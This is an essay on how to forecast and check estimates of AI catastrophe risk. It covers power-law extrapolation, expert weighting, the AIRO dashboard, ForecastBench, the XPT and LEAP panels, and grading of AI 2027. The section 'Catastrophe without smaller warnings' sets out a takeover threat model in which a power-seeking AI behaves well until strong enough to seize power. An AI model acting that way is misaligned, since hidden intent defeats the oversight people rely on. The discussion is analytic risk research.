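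*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) extrapolates from recorded cyber losses to events 1,000 times as large as the MOVEit breach, the largest in its data. It fits a power law to 10,000 random resamplings of the data, which is a good way to estimate how much the exponent α might vary by chance. But resampling can't show whether losses stop following that power law beyond the largest event on record.

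For each of 21 language models, *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) fitted an earthquake-style law to the model's errors on easy questions and used it to predict the number of very severe errors on hard ones. The predictions ranked the models somewhat better than chance (a correlation of 0.44), but they were too low for 17 models and within a factor of 1.5 for only four. Harder questions made errors more common at every level of severity. AI systems will probably do harder and more important jobs in 2045 than in 2028, so forecasts based on early incidents could be too low for the same reason.

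The frequency and size of incidents may also move in opposite directions. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, incidents per unit of use seem to be falling while the largest losses are rising. Someone who tracked only the incident rate would think the danger was shrinking.

Nora can use the table to check what her forecasts imply. To get 6% by extrapolation alone, she would have to believe that half of all incidents with 1,000 deaths reach 10,000, and that one in 69 kills a tenth of humanity. She doesn't believe that about software failures. Most of her 6% comes from people losing control of power-seeking systems, which she regards as a different process from an ordinary accident that grows.

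### Catastrophe without smaller warnings

An AI system that wanted power and understood its situation would have good reason to behave well until it was strong enough to take it. Catastrophe might then come without a series of smaller, worsening disasters beforehand, and a forecaster who relied on such a series for warning would grow less worried each year until the catastrophe happened.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes the mistake of inferring future risks only from past experience, which it calls the Lucretius problem. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) models AI systems in which a small random fluctuation near a threshold sets off a sudden, large change. If AI systems behave like that, a lack of incidents below the threshold is weak evidence about what would happen above it.

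Successful precautions would make the problem worse by raising the share of catastrophes that come without warning. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected warning events to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe. If warnings preceded half of all potential takeovers, and people used them to prevent four-fifths of that half, then out of 100 potential takeovers, 50 would happen without warning and 10 despite one. Five-sixths of actual takeovers would therefore come without warning.

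One reply is that the objection holds only if every dangerous system is both patient and competent. Developers will release many systems of varying ability, and a weaker one might try too early and fail in public. That seems plausible, but it gives no reason to expect that a failed attempt would kill 1,000 people. Developers might catch it in testing, before it did any harm.

A better reply is to put a number on the objection. Nora gives a 70% chance of reaching the end of 2028 without an incident, in which case her estimate would fall from 6% to 3.9%. Futures with no incident by then therefore account for 2.7 points of her 6%, or nearly half. Someone who thinks warnings are even less likely can publish a smaller drop, but the averaging constraint then requires a smaller rise if an incident happens.

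Forecasters can predict test results as well as harms, such as whether researchers will find that a model behaves better when there are signs that they are watching. They can also estimate the risk of events that have never happened. Carpenter and colleagues point to an American terrorism insurance programme that requires insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. They propose that one group write detailed AI disaster scenarios and that underwriters independently estimate the probability and cost of each. These estimates would still be judgements, but they would cover disasters that a count of past incidents leaves out. For takeover in particular, the objection is strong enough that forecasters should not rely on smaller harms alone.

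### Weighting forecasters by test questions

In the 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model, a method for using experts' judgement when data are missing. Experts answer the question of interest along with a set of calibration questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. The analyst gives more weight to experts who do well on the calibration questions.

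For each quantity, experts give a middle estimate and a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value. The first score, statistical accuracy, measures how plausible an expert's results would be if the expert's probabilities were right. An expert who gives ten ranges should capture about nine of the true values. If each range really had a 90% chance of containing the true value, the chance of capturing four or fewer would be about 1 in 7,000, so an expert who captures only four gets a score close to zero. The second score, informativeness, is higher for narrower ranges. The analyst weights each expert in proportion to the product of the two scores.

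Suppose Ann scores 0.5 for accuracy and 1.2 for informativeness, and Ben scores 0.02 and 2.0. Multiplying each person's two scores gives 0.6 for Ann and 0.04 for Ben, so Ann gets 94% of the weight even though Ben gave narrower ranges. If Ann put the probability of catastrophe at 1% and Ben put it at 10%, the weighted average would be about 1.6%, compared with 5.5% for a simple average. If their scores were swapped, the weighted average would be 9.4%.

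Analysts have used the classical model for nuclear safety, food-borne disease, melting ice sheets and a long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reviews 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. About three-quarters of the experts did so poorly that, if their probabilities were right, results at least that bad would occur less than 5% of the time. When Cooke and colleagues weighted experts by their answers to about 80% of a study's questions and tested the weights on the rest, the weighted forecasts beat equally weighted ones in 42 of the 49 studies.

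They also checked whether some experts were better or just luckier. They shuffled the answers among the experts on each panel 1,000 times and compared the shuffled panels with the real one. If skill made no difference, the real panel's average accuracy should have exceeded 95% of the shuffled averages in two or three studies, but it did so in 20.

Most of the gain in accuracy came from asking experts for ranges, with weighting adding only a little. Averaging the experts' middle estimates gave a typical error 1.65 times that of the weighted forecasts and 1.46 times that of forecasts that combined the experts' full ranges with equal weights.

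The weights can also depend heavily on the choice of questions. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, Cooke and colleagues tried all 560 ways of leaving out three questions. Seven experts received all the weight in some versions and none in others.

The main difficulty in applying the model to AI catastrophe is finding suitable calibration questions. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, explain that these should come from the experts' own field. A food safety expert, for example, might be asked how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef tested positive for salmonella. Nora could forecast next year's AI spending or benchmark scores, but these have much less in common with the end of civilisation than one salmonella count has with another.

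Skill at near forecasts may not carry over to distant ones either. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) points out that people who forecast the near future learn that things usually change more slowly than they expect, and that this lesson could hurt their forecasts of distant events. The classical model's record doesn't resolve this concern, because the outcomes the experts had been hired to forecast were rarely available, and Cooke and colleagues mostly had to test the weights on other calibration questions.

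*Scalable Delphi* (2026) applied a similar check to panels of AI models that estimate cybersecurity risks. The panels predicted how often an AI agent would succeed at hacking tasks, given the results of other agents, and were typically off by about five percentage points. This shows that the panels can estimate a missing test result, but estimating the damage from an attack that nobody has yet carried out is much harder.

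### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard that draws on all three methods. AI models forecast both catastrophe and smaller harms, and estimate how the risk would change if AI improved faster than expected. The institute bases its case for trusting these forecasts on how well AI systems have done on other questions.

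The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains that the dashboard uses four eligible models, one per family, with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI benchmarks. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. According to the project's web page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the forecasts run weekly. Each model does its own web research and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The dashboard shows the unweighted median, which for four forecasts is the average of the middle two.

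A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, and the horizons run from six months to 2100. These were some of the forecasts at launch:

| Horizon | Catastrophe caused by AI | Catastrophe from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

The four models' probabilities of an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The middle two forecasts must therefore add up to 12%, so the mean is 5.25% and every model except Opus 5 gave at least 4.5%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from four independent forecasters, because the models come from two companies and can read the same web pages, possibly including one another's forecasts.

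Nora's figure is also 6%, but the match doesn't confirm her figure. Hers is conditional on no international halt coming first, while AIRO's headline figure is not. When the institute asked the human experts on its panel a similar question a few months earlier, they gave 2%.

AIRO also forecasts the total harm from AI-related incidents at several severity thresholds. Deaths, illness or economic damage can each meet a threshold, so 100,000 deaths counts the same as $220 billion of damage. Harford sees an advantage in having several thresholds, because people can observe the smaller losses and may learn from them about the larger ones. But these are running totals, so a thousand accidents with 100 deaths each would reach 100,000 deaths even though no single accident was large. To extrapolate as in the earlier table, a forecaster needs the sizes of single events.

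A forecast's meaning also depends on how much financial damage it treats as equivalent to one death. For AIRO's forecast, the figure is $2.2 million, the same as for Nora's. The institute's expert panel considered an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, which is $2 billion per death. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, gave more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion as examples of a catastrophic outcome, which is $100,000 per death. Those experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a chance above 10% of such an outcome by 2030. Because a very expensive cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify, these forecasts are less alarming than they sound beside AIRO's 0.47%.

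The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance to its smaller event by 2050. If we count only deaths, this and the 2% for a catastrophe imply an α of about 0.23, so a tenfold rise in deaths would make an event only 1.7 times rarer. Either these experts, like Nora, expect catastrophe to come from a different process than smaller events, or they didn't compare their two answers.

To link catastrophe risk to AI progress, each model forecasts the top score on the Epoch index six months ahead. At launch, the median forecast for 10 March 2027 was 176. Each model then assumed faster progress, with the top score reaching a level that the model had given only a 25% chance of being exceeded. Under that assumption, the models' forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by an ensemble factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%.

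In March 2027 readers will be able to look up the actual score and see whether the forecasts have moved in the direction the models predicted. This would test the models' consistency, but not whether 0.47% was right. The test will also be messy because the dashboard replaces its models as better ones appear. Harford quotes less than 5% for 2050, apparently from a later run, and his readers can't tell whether news, noise or a new model caused the drop. To help readers interpret such changes, the institute could run the old and new models side by side for a few weeks.

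### What ForecastBench can support

The Forecasting Research Institute's main evidence that AI models can forecast well comes from ForecastBench, its own benchmark. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Half of the benchmark's question types come from data series such as share prices and conflict records, and the other half from forecasting platforms and prediction markets.

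"Statistically indistinguishable" means that the data don't rule out equal accuracy, which is weaker than showing it. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that the institute admits gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although superforecasters do better in teams. It also says that AI systems may be copying the market prices they see. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters' median, had clearly beaten those prices after correcting for the number of comparisons. Copying would therefore not by itself make the AI systems worse than people.

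The systems at parity came from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, and none was among AIRO's four models. Alexander puts general-purpose models about six months behind specialised forecasting systems, so this gap may soon close. The difference between the questions is more serious, because being right about next month's share prices is weak evidence that a model can tell a 0.5% risk of catastrophe from a 0.05% one, or forecast as far ahead as 2050.

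The institute's own researchers found a reason for caution in *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026). They had 28 AI models forecast quantities in simulated worlds from the strategy game Freeciv. More capable models forecast more accurately at the shortest horizon (a correlation of 0.67 between capability and accuracy) but less accurately at the longest (−0.42). On yes-or-no questions about the same worlds, however, more capable models did better, and ForecastBench has used only yes-or-no questions.

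The more capable models were better at detecting rapid growth but extrapolated it too far, so their high-end forecasts were far too high when growth stopped. Scores on yes-or-no questions don't reveal this error. Someone who expects a treasury to double and someone who expects it to grow a millionfold can both answer "99% yes" when asked whether it will grow, and they get the same score. Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in 1,339 American measles seasons. In another test, Claude Opus 4.6's response mentioned the possibility that a currency reform would end Brazil's hyperinflation, but its central forecast still followed the trend and was about seven million times too high.

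AI is also progressing quickly and might slow down, so AIRO's models could be overestimating the danger in 2050 in the same way. But Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Nobody knows which error is larger, so AIRO's 6% is best treated as one more informed opinion, with unusually clear definitions and a regular schedule.

### What one result is worth

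At the end of 2028, readers can score Nora's 30% forecast. Her Brier score will be (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if no incident has happened and (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if one has. She will look quite good in the first case and rather bad in the second, although 30% may have been the right probability in either.

A sceptic might have given the incident a 10% chance, compared with Nora's 30%. If no incident happens, the sceptic gets the better score, 0.01. But the sceptic gave that outcome a 90% chance and Nora gave it 70%, so the evidence favours the sceptic by only 1.3 to 1. If an incident does happen, the evidence favours Nora by 3 to 1.

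Even that applies only to Nora's 30% forecast for the incident. Someone who gives the incident the same chance but puts the catastrophe at 0.1% will get the same score. Whether the incident happens affects Nora's 6% forecast for the catastrophe only through her claim that the incident is about twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming, and the score doesn't test that claim.

On average, it would take 20 to 26 unrelated questions like this one to favour either forecaster by 20 to 1. Adding thresholds of 10 and 100 deaths to the same question would help less than adding two unrelated questions, because one bad accident could settle all three. When forecasters are closely matched, even a season of questions may not show which is better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question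 in a Metaculus tournament. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 94% of the time. Nora should therefore publish about two dozen short-term forecasts on different parts of her argument, including only one about the incident.

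## What scored near-term forecasts have shown

If Nora publishes two dozen short-term forecasts and does well on them, readers will know that she is good at short-term questions about AI. This is evidence for her 6% estimate of catastrophe only if people who are good at such questions also tend to judge catastrophic risk well. Nobody can test that directly before the outcome is known, but researchers can check whether people who forecast well tend to agree about the danger. Most of the evidence comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose shorter-term questions have begun to resolve.

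### Who took part in the tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or existential risk in general. Participants first forecast alone, then in a team of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in a team that mixed the two. In the fourth and final stage, they read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts at each stage.

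The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20% and of human extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. The two groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI, where experts gave extinction a 3% chance, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

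People who gave high probabilities of catastrophe from AI also tended to give high probabilities for pandemics and nuclear weapons. Knowledge of AI can't explain that, so part of the disagreement is probably about how dangerous the world is in general. Yet the participants who were most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-term indicators. This limits what later scoring can show, because two people who make the same forecasts for 2024 get the same score, however much they disagree about 2100.

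The experts weren't a random sample of their fields. About 42% had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Also, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader of the announcement suggested that the experts who stayed to debate the end of the world with strangers were unusually open to strange ideas, and therefore to arguments for alarm.

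The institute couldn't pay participants for accurate forecasts about 2100, so it experimented with bonuses for predicting what other participants would say. Those who did this best gave lower probabilities than the others for every kind of catastrophe. This is weak support for the sceptics, though they sometimes cite it. If people partly assume that others think as they do, someone with middling views will predict the group well without special knowledge of AI, and someone with an unusually high estimate will predict it badly even if the estimate is right.

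### The first scores

By September 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute published its accuracy study, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Those 38 covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI progress. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

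| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The experts and the superforecasters both expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters did worse on all four questions. All four results came from the same surprise, which was how quickly language models improved. Counted as one surprise, the evidence favours the experts by about 3 to 1. That is closer to the truth than the figure of about 65 to 1 we would get by multiplying the ratios for the four results as if they were independent.

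Across all the questions in their own fields, the experts were no more accurate than the superforecasters, partly because they did worse on climate technology. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram by 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and the superforecasters 0.32 million, but the real amount was 0.01 million. The experts forecast faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. The AI experts and climate experts were different people, but a general tendency to expect fast progress in one's own field would produce this pattern without any special insight into AI.

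Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The institute points out that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

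The study's most important result for judging catastrophe estimates is that participants' accuracy was not visibly related to how worried they were. When the institute compared participants' scores on the resolved questions with their estimates of various long-term risks, all the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant. Readers therefore could not have decided whether to worry more or less about AI by following the best short-term forecasters.

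Luck could still be masking a weak correlation between skill and worry. If luck accounts for three-quarters of the variation in people's scores, a true correlation of 0.2 would show up as only 0.1, which chance alone can easily produce with at most 169 participants. The scores also combined questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, so they measured judgement about AI only roughly.

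### A panel that answers every month

The institute's standing panel on AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts from industry, universities and policy work, who answer new questions each month alongside 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The institute plans to continue the panel until 2028. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that questioning the same people repeatedly may help separate real changes of mind from noise, which one-off surveys can't do.

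*Introducing LEAP* reports almost no sign that AI company staff forecast faster progress than economists do. Of 408 comparisons between professional groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference; chance alone would have produced about 20.

In the ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the chance of a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of people within a five-year period. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked for estimates under two assumptions about AI in 2030. The median expert gave a 1% chance by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI is still only a capable assistant, and 5% and 10% if it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work.

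Even the last of these is lower than the 12% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament for the same death toll by 2100, without assuming rapid progress. AI advanced faster in between than most forecasters had expected, so news about AI probably did not cause the drop. More likely, the institute recruited different people. Anyone who quotes expert opinion on catastrophe should therefore say which experts gave it.

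Few of LEAP's forecasts have resolved, but AI progress has already exceeded several. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, compared forecasts by panelists and others with actual outcomes (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). The table combines some of his comparisons with a forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025).

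| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most said 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | Most said 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters said $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem or substantially helps to | Experts gave 10% by 2027 | September 2026 |

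The panel also underestimated progress on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Only 23% of experts predicted that AI would have nearly mastered it by the end of 2030. Todd was more optimistic than most panelists and forecast a top score of 32% by the end of 2026, but the top score had reached 94% by September.

However, an early count like this will exaggerate how much forecasters underestimate AI progress. If someone forecasts a score for December 2026 and AI passes it in April, we know by April that the forecast was too low, but we can't know that a forecast was too high until December. Three of the four rows in the table resolved before their deadlines, while forecasts that were too high are still unresolved. The bias is probably too small to reverse Todd's finding, because some of the misses are so large. Most forecasters were right about the economy, though, expecting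 no large effects on employment or output by now.

One well-known LEAP figure can't be scored as a probability. The average expert expected 23% of panelists to say, in 2030, that the world most closely matched a scenario of rapid progress. The first reports presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone certain that progress will be moderate would also answer 23% if they expected 23% of the panel to say it was rapid. The blogger titotal explained the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the institute corrected its wording.

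Panelists seem to be learning from their forecasting errors. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, among experts who answered both the first and eighth surveys, the share who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, rose from 38% to 53%.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* contains many dated predictions about 2025. In February 2026, two of its authors checked them in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). For each quantity, they estimated the pace of actual progress as a multiple of the scenario's pace. If a benchmark score took eight months to make a gain that the scenario predicted would take four, the multiplier would be 0.5.

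Overall, the quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. But in the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, while the actual best score reached only 74.5%. By July 2026, with more data, the authors' preliminary estimate of the overall pace was about 75%.

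At 65% of the scenario's pace, the progression from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo warn that this calculation is too simple, because it leaves out the slowdown they expected in the growth of computing power and staff. When they included it in February, the 65% pace gave dates from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

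The percentage depends a good deal on how it is calculated. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped related predictions before averaging, and different ways of doing so gave 58% to 66%. Treating the predictions individually gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They considered this a worse measure, but critics and admirers could each cite the number that supported their view.

Some of the inputs were also shaky. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete had grown 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the authors' 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in their published curve, which contained an error. They had to guess how much computing power companies had used in their largest training runs. They marked AI's contribution to research as behind schedule mainly because they had lowered their estimate of its starting level.

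The full list of predictions and outcomes is public, so others can redo the grading. But the grade can't replace a Brier score, because a scenario describes one possible course of events without giving its probability. The grade also measures the speed of AI progress, and none of the listed quantities, such as benchmark scores, revenue and computing power, is direct evidence about whether AI systems will seek power or whether people will manage to stop them.

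### Worried forecasters, company leaders and a famous problem

A second group of worried forecasters did better than *AI 2027* on benchmarks. The newsletter AI Digest collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results. The median forecast for the best FrontierMath score was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. The forecasts were also nearly right for a test of machine learning research, a little too high for SWE-bench Verified and 20 points too low for a cybersecurity test.

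The survey's participants were less accurate about AI's effects on the world. They expected three leading AI companies to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the true share. On the research benchmarks, participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored no better than those who expected it later. The survey can't show whether worry about AI is correlated with accuracy, because hardly any unworried people took part.

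In Todd's ranking of forecasters over the last 18 months, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI researchers did somewhat better. Most company leaders were slightly too optimistic. If they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

Todd's verdict on the leaders is the least certain part of this ranking because leaders seldom give a probability or define what they are predicting. *Introducing LEAP* quotes Elon Musk as writing in December 2024 that it was "increasingly likely" that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. Readers could judge that forecast badly wrong or nearly right, depending on what they mean by intelligence. Leaders can also see their own unreleased models, which helps them forecast next year's AI but not whether people will control AI in 2045.

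The most striking miss was in mathematics. Todd reports that in 2024 AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published its agents' computer-checked solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier.

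A median date is a poor guide to how surprised someone should be by an early success, because a researcher whose median is 2054 might still give 2026 a 1% chance or a 10% chance. The experts on LEAP gave a 10% chance by 2027. Todd, who was more bullish than most, gave 7%. Neither figure was absurd, but probably almost no one in these groups had thought success was likely.

In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic gave a solution of this kind twice the probability that the median worried participant did, so people who fear AI can't claim this result as a success for their forecasts.

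### From capability to catastrophe

Several groups have in effect said how much their estimates should change if AI progresses faster than they expected. LEAP's median expert gave a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2050 overall and 5% if progress is rapid. A reader who concludes from the experts' misses that progress will certainly be rapid can therefore replace 2% with 5%, but the panel's answers don't support 25%. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters said they would more than quadruple their estimate of extinction by 2100 if AGI or a comparable transformation arrived by 2070. Four times their original 0.38% is about 1.5%, which is half the experts' estimate without that assumption.

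The correction is even smaller for the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument. If we raised their probabilities to 100% for the first two steps, that people can build powerful AI and would want to, the product of all six steps would rise only from about 0.21% to 0.29%. They disagreed with Carlsmith mainly about recovery from an AI disaster, which no benchmark has tested.

If Nora became certain that her first step would happen, her total would rise from 6% to 7.2%. She might also raise her estimates for later steps, since faster progress can affect those too. In LEAP's ninth survey, optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. If she raised the chance that developers use power-seeking systems from 30% to 35%, and the chance that people fail to contain them from 40% to 45%, her main path would come to 7.9% and her total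 to 9.1%. That is a substantial change, but it depends on her argument about time to adapt, not on anyone's forecasting record.

People who are worried about AI can argue that this treats the steps as too independent. Superforecasters learn from ordinary questions that dramatic change is rare. If they used that rule for benchmarks and it failed, they may also have used it when they judged that people would contain a dangerous system. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that a sceptic relied on the rule throughout. The reader would put the risk at 10% if the sceptic did and 1% if not, which averages to 5.5%. If evidence that the rule is unreliable for AI favours the first possibility by 3 to 1, that possibility becomes 75% likely and the reader's estimate rises to about 7.8%.

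A reader of the tournament announcement pointed out that Samotsvety, a forecasting group with an outstanding record, and the forecasting website Metaculus both gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader saw this as some further support for the worried side, but admitted that the sample was tiny and that a worried person was more likely to notice these two examples.

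Sceptics can reply that AI has gone well past the level of an Olympiad gold medallist without causing disaster or changing the economy much. Anyone who expected systems this capable to cause upheaval should therefore now think it less likely that capable systems will do so. Sceptics can add that the no-change rule beat individual forecasters in the tournament, partly because people gave too much probability to unlikely events. These arguments somewhat weaken predictions of sudden mass unemployment. They weaken Nora's 6% less, because a power-seeking system could gain by behaving well until people had given it more to do.

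The sceptics have a slightly stronger case on whether better forecasters are more worried about AI catastrophe, because no study has yet found that they are. But a record of underestimating AI does weaken particular reasons for being relaxed. A sceptic who wrote in 2022 that AI would be unable to do original mathematics for decades can no longer rely on that reason and should give readers a new estimate, while nothing so far has undermined the reasoning of one who wrote that governments would shut down a dangerous system. Readers can only distinguish these cases if sceptics publish their reasoning, which is another reason to publish it.

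It may take a long time to get scores that bear on the later steps. Alexander thinks researchers now need to learn how AI forecasters' success declines on less traditional questions. This gap in knowledge also weakens the case for relying on AIRO, the dashboard of AI forecasts. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The result would clearly test their views on capability but, again, not their views on control.

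LEAP's question about an AI-caused event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage concerns actual harm, but it distinguishes poorly between experts and superforecasters. The median expert put the chance by 2050 at 62%, and the median superforecaster put it at 70%. Both thought that such an event, if it happened, was equally likely to come before or after the end of 2035, which implies a chance by then of roughly 31% for the experts and 35% for the superforecasters. If the event happens by then, the result will favour the superforecasters' forecast by about 1.1 to 1.

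## Checking a published estimate and holding its author to it

A typical reader can do most of the checks below in a few minutes, without special knowledge of AI. They should go in this order, because nobody can test the arithmetic behind an event's probability if the author hasn't defined the event.

| Check | What to do | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Invent some borderline disasters and ask whether two strangers would agree on which ones count | The strangers would have to ask the author |
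| Steps | Find a probability for each step and see whether it assumes the earlier ones | A critic can dispute only the total |
| Arithmetic | Multiply the steps, add the other paths and compare the result with the author's other figures | The figures disagree and the author doesn't explain why |
| Range | Look for a central figure and a statement of what the two ends bound | Nobody could tell whether a later estimate fell outside it |
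| Stated evidence | Find an event that would raise the estimate, and how far the estimate falls without it | Only bad news counts |
| Log | Compare the latest entry with the archived copy of the first | The event, the deadline or an old figure has changed without a note |
| Resolved forecasts | Score every forecast whose deadline has passed, and compare the scores with a rival's | The author leaves out the misses or explains them away |

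In the last check, the original score stands even if the author has an excuse for a failed forecast. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) describes two such excuses, that the predicted event almost happened or that it will happen eventually. Either may be true. But an author who thinks near misses are informative can publish a forecast about them beforehand, and one who thinks an event is only late can publish a new date.

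### Nora's complete statement

Nora's short statement brings together the figures from the earlier sections:

> As of 31 December 2026, I give a 6% chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by the end of 2050, if no US–Chinese halt comes first. I think there is an 80% chance that my estimate would be between 2% and 13% after a year's study. Multiplying my probabilities for powerful AI (80%), some developer using power-seeking systems (30%), people losing control of them (40%) and mass death (50%) gives 4.8%, and other paths add 1.2 points. If an unintended AI incident causes 1,000 deaths or $2.2 billion of damage by the end of 2028, which I think is 30% likely, I will raise my estimate to 11%; otherwise I will lower it to 3.9%. These are my own views, before deferring to anyone. My website has the full definitions, an archived log with quarterly entries, and two dozen forecasts that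 resolve sooner.

A checker soon finds an ambiguity in Nora's definition, which counts deaths from a weapon that people could not have made without an AI system's help. Suppose terrorists use AI to make a virus in one year that a skilled team could have made in ten without it. Two strangers could easily disagree about whether deaths from that virus count. Nora therefore adds a rule that a weapon counts if its makers relied on an AI system for a step that none of them had the training to do. She logs the rule as a dated correction and notes that it doesn't change her 6% estimate.

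The steps and the arithmetic pass. The four steps and the other paths come to 6%, and so does the weighted average of 11% and 3.9%. Nora's website gives the step probabilities she would use after an incident. From those and the averaging constraint, a checker can work out the ones she should use without an incident, which she didn't publish. If 2028 ends without an incident, her second and third steps should be about 24% and 32%. A critic might well ask why two years without a serious accident should make people so much better at containing AI.

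She gives a central figure for her range and says what the range means, but her short statement leaves out the assumption that her errors on the four steps are unrelated. A reader who doesn't visit the website will think the range is more certain than it is. Her stated evidence passes the check because she has committed herself to a lower figure as well as a higher one.

On the day she publishes, the log has one entry and none of the forecasts has resolved, so a reader shouldn't give her credit for either yet. Somebody has to return at the end of 2028 to do the last two checks.

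### Paul Christiano's warning in Toronto

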